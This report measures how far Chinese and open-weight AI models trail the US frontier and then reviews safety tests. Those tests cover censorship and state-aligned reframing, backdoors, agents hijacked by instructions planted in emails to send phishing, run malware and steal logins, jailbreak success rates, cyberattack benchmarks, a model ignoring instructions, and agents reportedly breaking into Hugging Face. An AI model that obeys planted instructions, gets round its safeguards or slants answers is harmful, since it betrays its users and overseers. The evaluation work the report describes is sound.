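Epoch AI gives two reasons even this estimate of the lag may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. The leading closed labs also do not release all their best models.

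### Epoch AI's estimate for China

Epoch AI compared the two countries' models around the turn of the year, after the release of GPT-5.2. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The rule for catching up was different here, as Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point and did not use resampled fits. The seven-month figure also covers three years, including the long wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4, while the four-month figure covers only five months of 2026. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that China gained three months.

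By spring 2026, comparing Chinese models with the US frontier had become nearly the same as comparing open models with it. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the May table, higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max preview at 150.2.

### The lag of Qwen3.5

Qwen3.5 never entered Epoch AI's average because a better open model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, had come out three weeks earlier. But the May table has enough data to calculate Qwen3.5's own lag.

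The hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, scores 146.1. The refitting lowered it from Epoch AI's earlier figure of 147. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3, and the smaller o4-mini scores 146.9. OpenAI released both on 16 April 2025, ten months before Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026.

The lag would be longer if an earlier American model had also passed 146.1. The best candidates fall short:

| American model | Release | ECI |
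|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 |

The Gemini figure comes from a different Epoch AI table than the May one, but o3 has almost the same score in both. OpenAI's o1-pro, from March 2025, has no ECI score, and a high one would add only a month to the gap. Counting from OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, rather than from its release, would add four months.

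The error ranges matter much more. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3.5-Plus is 143.0 to 153.0. If the model scored 143.0 and every other score stayed the same, the first better American model would be Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and the lag would be ten and a half months. At 153.0, it would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag would be three months. This spread probably overstates the uncertainty, because the ranges for o3 and GPT-5 are also wide and skewed in the same direction, which suggests that the models share much of the error. Epoch AI compares models within each refit for this reason.

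Small score differences can also change the lag by months. Under the one-point rule that Epoch AI used for China, Qwen3.5 is 0.16 points too low to count as o3's equal, so its lag stays at ten months. Z.ai's GLM-5 scores half a point higher, which is enough to count as o3's equal and reduces its lag to eight months or less.

Calculating the lag from the trend avoids such jumps. The best American model in the table on the day of Qwen3.5's release was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 155.9. Qwen3.5 trailed it by 9.8 points, or a little over eight months at the trend rate of 14 points a year. Eight to ten months is a fair central estimate on this index, considerably longer than commentators supposed in February.

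Alibaba's open model from July 2025 scores 145.8 on the ECI, almost the same as Qwen3.5, and trailed o3 by just over three months when it was released. Alibaba's open models therefore barely improved on the ECI in seven months, while the frontier advanced. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, scores rose from 29 for Qwen3-235B to 45 for Qwen3.5. That index gives more weight to the agent tasks on which Qwen3.5 improved most, which may explain much of the difference.

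### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It had also judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, to be the best Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

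CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI. It fitted individual tasks and left out the slope:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If θ equals δ, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from results covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

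CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves one time in ten. The two models should differ little on tasks that V4 nearly always solves.

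The individual results are less dramatic:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |

On PortBench, the odds of success differ by a factor of four or five rather than 14. A benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can, and averaging over them shrinks the ratio. A single ability score also cannot fit every field equally well.

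V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public science and mathematics tests. It fell behind on PortBench and the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, the two tests outside cybersecurity whose tasks are not public. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden test cases check the result. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which has shown the semi-private version to only a few outside parties.

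According to CAISI, the results in DeepSeek's own report make V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's benchmarks make it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so they imply a lag about six months longer.

### Whether CAISI's result can be trusted

CAISI's results are open to objection because the agency belongs to the US Commerce Department, which administers the chip export controls and has an interest in how well they seem to work. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench or check its tasks for a bias towards American models. CAISI also chose to weight all fields equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine results it published, so up to a fifth of the overall score may rest on that test.

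CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. Its handling of ARC-AGI-2 did not favor the American models either. CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower than the official ones from ARC Prize, which averages the tasks differently.

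Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means readers have to rely on the tester's honesty and competence. The best check would be for someone outside the US government to find the same pattern with other private tests.

### Private and public benchmarks

In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, based mainly on data collected by Epoch AI, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

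Without using an index, the analysts marked score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. They then counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts kept about 110 such pairs.

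A longer lag on private tests could mean that developers of open models trained on public benchmarks or tuned their models to them, as Nathan Lambert suspected of Qwen3.5 in February. But some of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep their tasks secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private mathematics problems in FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach thresholds sooner.

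Choosing the pairs also required judgement, because few benchmarks had results for every important model and somebody had to decide whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed American model, made most of these decisions, and the analysts overruled it when they thought it was too cautious. They published the data and the reasons for each choice, so in this case outsiders can check the work.

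The private result is close to CAISI's figure of eight months for V4, which is good evidence that CAISI did not simply invent the gap. Both results could still be biased in the same way if private tests happen to cover the abilities in which closed labs invest most.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The shortest lags come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) compared each open model that set a new high score among open models with the first closed model to score at least as high. As of 17 June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

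For V4, this lag is barely a quarter of CAISI's figure. The index consists largely of public benchmarks, and the blogger scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58 per cent of its weight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) argues that the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The shorter lag might therefore be more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant, but the longer one is a better guide to how close China is to inventing the next generation of models.

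A short lag can also go with a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is measured from GPT-5.4, not from Fable 5, which came out a week before GLM-5.2.

### Gaps in per cent

The most quoted figure of the spring was the 2.7 per cent gap in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. It is based on voters' preferences on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

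The percentage gap has no useful meaning, because the zero of a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent and nothing else would change. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage on the kind of questions that visitors ask and can judge for themselves. It can't be converted into months without a history of the ratings, and it leaves out tasks too long for visitors to sit through.

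The gap has nonetheless narrowed since 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points in May 2023, enough to win about 85 per cent of votes. The Next Web compared the 2.7 per cent with an earlier gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks", but that is a different measure.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, also estimates China's shortfall as a percentage. Its estimate fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

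The percentage gap between models' scores shrinks when a test becomes too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3 per cent below GPT-5.5 on one set of school mathematics problems, where both scored above 95, and 44 per cent below it on PortBench. An average gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests it includes.

### The reference model and the date

People who agree on the tests can still disagree about which American model to count from. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has passed to a new model 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If a Chinese model falls just short of one American release, its lag may have to be measured from that release instead of the next one, which adds several weeks.

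The gap also depends on the size and price of the American model used for comparison. CAISI looked for an American model with about the same ability and cost as V4 and found only GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 to V4's 800. OpenAI had released it just over five weeks before V4. So DeepSeek was eight months behind America's best models but not behind its small, cheap ones. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared.

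American companies also hold back some of their models. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave selected outside organisations access. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161, higher than any model released by then. No Chinese model was near that score, so adding Mythos Preview to the record would not have changed the backward-looking lag in the spring. It would have widened the gap in points, and it lengthens the time needed to catch up with the best existing American model.

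The backward-looking lag could also change if every model were dated by when its developer first had it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* starts from a gap of less than two months, because Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Opus 4.6 scored 53. It then puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Public release dates are the only practical basis for a measurement, since nobody outside the companies knows most of the internal dates.

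### GLM-5.2 in June

CAISI's next overall assessment seemed to show China catching up. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with eight for V4. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

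But CAISI had changed the tests. It fitted the new scores to 15 benchmarks instead of 16, and the results no longer include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests. On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity for which CAISI lists both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 differ by at most 2.1 points, well within the margins of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and V4 scored 44.

Matching GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 nevertheless represents four months of American progress. The seven shared tests show almost none of that progress, so most of the apparent gain must come from the cyber tests or the change in the suite. The fall in the lag from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that the gap is narrowing.

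Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The test conditions favoured American models in one respect, because CAISI switched off the outer safety filters on three of them to measure their full ability. GLM-5.2 ran without such filters, as it would on a customer's own server.

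### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. American companies had released those three models in the previous seven weeks.

Some of the press took this as the end of the American lead. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" it. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* noted that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag.

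The measured lag again depended on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months using the models immediately above and below K3, and 2.9 months using trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

On the ECI, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months by the trend lines. From partial results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3, between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (February) and GPT-5.4 (March). The score is provisional because it relies partly on Moonshot's own figures and has a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

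K3's abilities were unusually uneven. The Decoder reported that it took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the visible part of a website, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39 per cent of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks had included no research-level mathematics or tests of very long texts.

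Experienced observers' estimates fell between those of the two indexes. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months at least, with a median guess of six. He thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice. The early government tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) don't settle the question because they cover only cyber capabilities.

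Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as Qwen3.5, with 95 billion active for each token. Alibaba reported scores comparable to those of Fable 5, which was then eight weeks old. On Arena, Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text but still trailed several of Anthropic's, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). In the same article, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, estimated the general gap at three to six months, with large differences between tasks.

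An eight-week lag for Qwen3.8-Max is credible only if Alibaba's own tests on public benchmarks can be trusted. In February, similar figures suggested Qwen3.5 was two or three months behind, but the ECI put the lag at eight to ten months.

### The autumn and Qwen4-Max

China's position continued to improve on some measures in the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 per cent followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, he said, it had been two or three years. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

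By contrast, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

Alibaba's later flagship, Qwen4-Max, scores 43 on a newer and much harder version of the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.5 scored 45 in February on an easier version, so the lower number does not indicate a decline. On version 4.3.2, where Qwen3.5 scores only 18, a score of 43 would put Qwen4-Max far above it but still below Claude Opus 5.

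The scores of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 could cause the same confusion. K2.6 scored 54 points in the spring and GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, but GLM-5.2 did better when yaroslavvb compared them on the same version.

### Whether the gap narrowed

The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, open models, average lag | 3 months, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider |
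| ECI, best open model at its release | 5 months, Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months, Kimi K3, July 2026 | About the same |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 6 months, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrower, on changed tests |
| 17 benchmarks, open models | Smallest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private, spring 2026 | Wider |
| Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months, DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 1.2 to 1.6 months, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Much narrower |
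| Arena ratings | More than 300 points, May 2023 | 39 points, March 2026 | Much narrower |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 9 per cent, May 2026 | About 3 per cent, October 2026 | Narrower |

The five-month lag for K2.6 comes from Epoch AI's May table, where the earliest American model to outperform it is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. This figure is a fairer comparison for K3 than Epoch AI's averages, because a model's lag is shortest on its release day and grows by a day every day until a better model replaces it. An average lag is therefore always longer than a release-day lag.

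Chinese models clearly closed much of the gap in what ordinary users notice and on public coding and agent benchmarks. On broader measures of ability, the lag held at roughly four to six months through the first seven months of 2026. On private tests, it was eight to ten months in the spring and had probably grown since DeepSeek-R1. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that, in cybersecurity alone, the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

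A steady lag in months can also mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. Mowshowitz said of the gap that "the months are denser now". The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A model six months behind the frontier therefore trails by 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one.

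Forecasts based on these trends also differ by index. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. A Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI level around 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model.

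## Safety, security and censorship tests of Chinese open-weight models

American officials object to both the security and the capability of Chinese models. When CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and says at least seven Chinese developers have formidable open-weight systems.

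Warnings about Chinese open-weight models often merge three separate risks. A company that uses a service hosted in China sends its data to an operator subject to Chinese law. A company that downloads the weights may get unwanted behaviour, such as a political slant or a backdoor (a harmful response that only a secret trigger sets off). And anyone can use a capable open-weight model to attack other people.

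Running the model locally avoids exposing data to its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the benefits of open weights. Airbnb's chief executive made the same point in answer to members of Congress. But running the model locally does not change what the weights contain or who else can download them.

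The published tests mostly concern those other two risks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so its results don't show how Z.ai treats customers' data.

### Results for Qwen3.5

Qwen3.5 did well in two sets of security tests, although its smallest models did badly in one of them. The security company F5, which sells protection against such attacks, ran that set on eight sizes of the model, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. F5's *AI Insights May 2026* (2026) gives the largest a score of 92.37 on its security index and the two smallest less than 2. A result for one size can therefore be very misleading about another, and many researchers test only the small ones.

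*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 120 models, including Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen3.5 models scored 98 to 99 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. They scored higher than the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models in the study. This suggests that Chinese models are not always easy to manipulate, though the tests use published attacks that any developer can train against.

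A model can also score well by refusing too much. Deniz and colleagues found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Political censorship may also lead Chinese models to refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models for help with political claims, including some that were critical of China but came from mainstream reporting and human rights documentation. It attributed part of the results of two Chinese laboratories to censorship, because their models avoided the subject whether or not the claim was false.

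China's own testers have found problems too. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute with no interest in making Chinese AI look bad, rated 15 Chinese models in July 2025, nine of them from Qwen. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk, so at least five Qwen models did worse than low risk. These ratings predate Qwen3.5.

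### How CAISI scores censorship

CAISI measures political censorship by asking a model questions on which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a known position. Each question comes with a list of the party's talking points. The model's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of a question's talking points that its answer agrees with, averaged over all the questions.

In late 2025 CAISI asked five models these questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was level with that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

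The comparison also included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, but CAISI published its scores only as bars on a chart, without figures. Since R1-0528 was the most censored model, Qwen3-Next-80B was presumably less censored overall. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. It later enlarged the set of questions, so scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

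An English-speaking customer would therefore see much less of Kimi K2 Thinking's slant than a Chinese-speaking one. One answer can agree with some of the party's points and contradict others, so a score of 26 per cent doesn't mean that the model censored 26 per cent of its answers.

### From refusing to reframing

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates refusals from slanted answers. It tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, including a small Qwen3.5 model. The tests used 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, and some trials named the subject in text instead of showing a picture. The study counted an answer as "state-aligned" if it advanced the Chinese government's account against the documented record, for example by describing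 a detention centre as a vocational school.

Across four generations of Qwen, such answers became much more common, while refusals became rarer overall:

| Model | State-aligned answers, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0 | 4.6 |

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a fluent, slanted answer. The share of state-aligned answers that overtly endorsed the official position also rose, from 47 per cent in the first generation of models to 75 per cent in the latest.

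Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, did the main scoring. Three human experts also labelled a sample of 200 answers. Their majority label matched Opus's for most of the answers Opus had marked as state-aligned, but Opus missed more than half of the answers the majority marked that way. The rates in the table are therefore more likely too low than too high, though the experts often disagreed with one another about what counted as state-aligned.

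The comparison between countries is less certain. With Opus as judge, Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 3.2 times as often as the two Western models. When GPT-5.5 or the majority of the human experts judged the answers, the ratio was 1.6, and the difference between individual models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap between Chinese and Western models was concentrated on sensitive subjects, which suggests more than a general difference in quality.

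The prompt's language affected every model. Chinese prompts raised the rate from 7.1 to 18.7 per cent in the Chinese models, and from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent in the Western ones, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Pixtral. Western companies have no obvious reason to build in such a slant, so some of the effect probably comes from the Chinese-language text that all the models trained on.

These figures can't be assumed to hold for the flagship Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B, the model tested. Qwen3.5-9B also differs from its predecessors in design, and Yang and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode, which is on by default.

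### Behaviour built into the weights

Running a model locally avoids filters on the developer's service, but not censorship trained into the model. Chinese law requires content filtering, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes companies implementing it in both ways. The paper notes that R1's avoidance of political questions carries over to models distilled from R1, which filters on DeepSeek's servers could not explain.

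*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also found the slant inside an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3-8B. The paper looked for features, or internal patterns of activity, that one model has and another lacks, and some of Qwen3-8B's corresponded to specific Chinese government narratives. The model normally gave a neutral reply to "What's on your mind?", but when the researchers strengthened one of these features, it brought up the corresponding narrative. Without this intervention, it declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. A company that downloads Qwen also gets these tendencies, although the Apache licence lets it retrain the model to reduce them.

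A backdoor would be much harder to find than a political slant, because a tester can list sensitive subjects in advance but not every possible trigger. A model with a backdoor would behave normally until it encountered its trigger. CAISI's official remit covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the agency's new name. Yet CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no test for backdoors. The censorship and jailbreak tests could reveal one only by luck, so they provide no evidence either way about whether Chinese weights contain backdoors.

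### Hijacked agents

An outsider can also trick an agent into harming its own user by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

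GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's July 2026 assessment than DeepSeek did in 2025, so DeepSeek's poor result does not reflect a weakness inherent to Chinese models. CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 published attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. These took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than against the closed American models.

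Running a model on a private server keeps a company's data from the model's developer, but an agent hijacked by planted instructions can still send that data to the attacker.

### Safeguards against misuse

When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison answered 8 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording and do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack when the request lacks such wording.

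GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether they were right, so the test doesn't establish how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm.

CAISI left the American models' outer filters on for these tests, although it switches them off when measuring ability. GLM-5.2 had no such filters, so the American models had an advantage that comes from being closed. The results describe what a user can get from each product, but they do not isolate how much care each company took in training, let alone a difference between countries.

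Developers can't enforce safeguards on weights they have published, because they can no longer monitor use, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. The model may still have been trained to refuse such requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The same limits on safeguards apply equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama.

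Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has accused Chinese rivals of distilling it, but their finding agrees with CAISI's about the previous version.

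### Cyber ability

Weak safeguards matter more if the model is good at cyberattacks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, shortly before the planned release of its weights. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the target.

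K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partly completed attacks. K3 never achieved full code execution, the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 came closer in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

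The testers concluded that K3, if directed to and given initial access, could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own. They also noted that the simulation makes an attacker look more capable, since it has no human defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms and is built so that an attack can succeed. The American models ran without their outer filters, so the public would have got less help from them. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

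The lag in cyber ability is similar to the overall lag. AISI estimates it at four to seven months for recent open models, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives more weight to the short exercises because it has more of them.

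Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, gives Epoch AI's estimate of the gap and ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The estimate is higher than AISI's, but Epoch AI uses its own index of cyber tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has grown since AISI's measurement.

The best open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was the weakest of the four at this task, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

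The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for any openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). By late October, then, K3's failure to achieve full code execution was no longer a good guide to what open models could do. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

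Epoch AI's own experiment was closer to real conditions. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

The same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group critical of GLM-5.2's release, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change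 its defences in a week, the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly covers some closed models but no open ones so far.

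## Downloads, derived models and actual use

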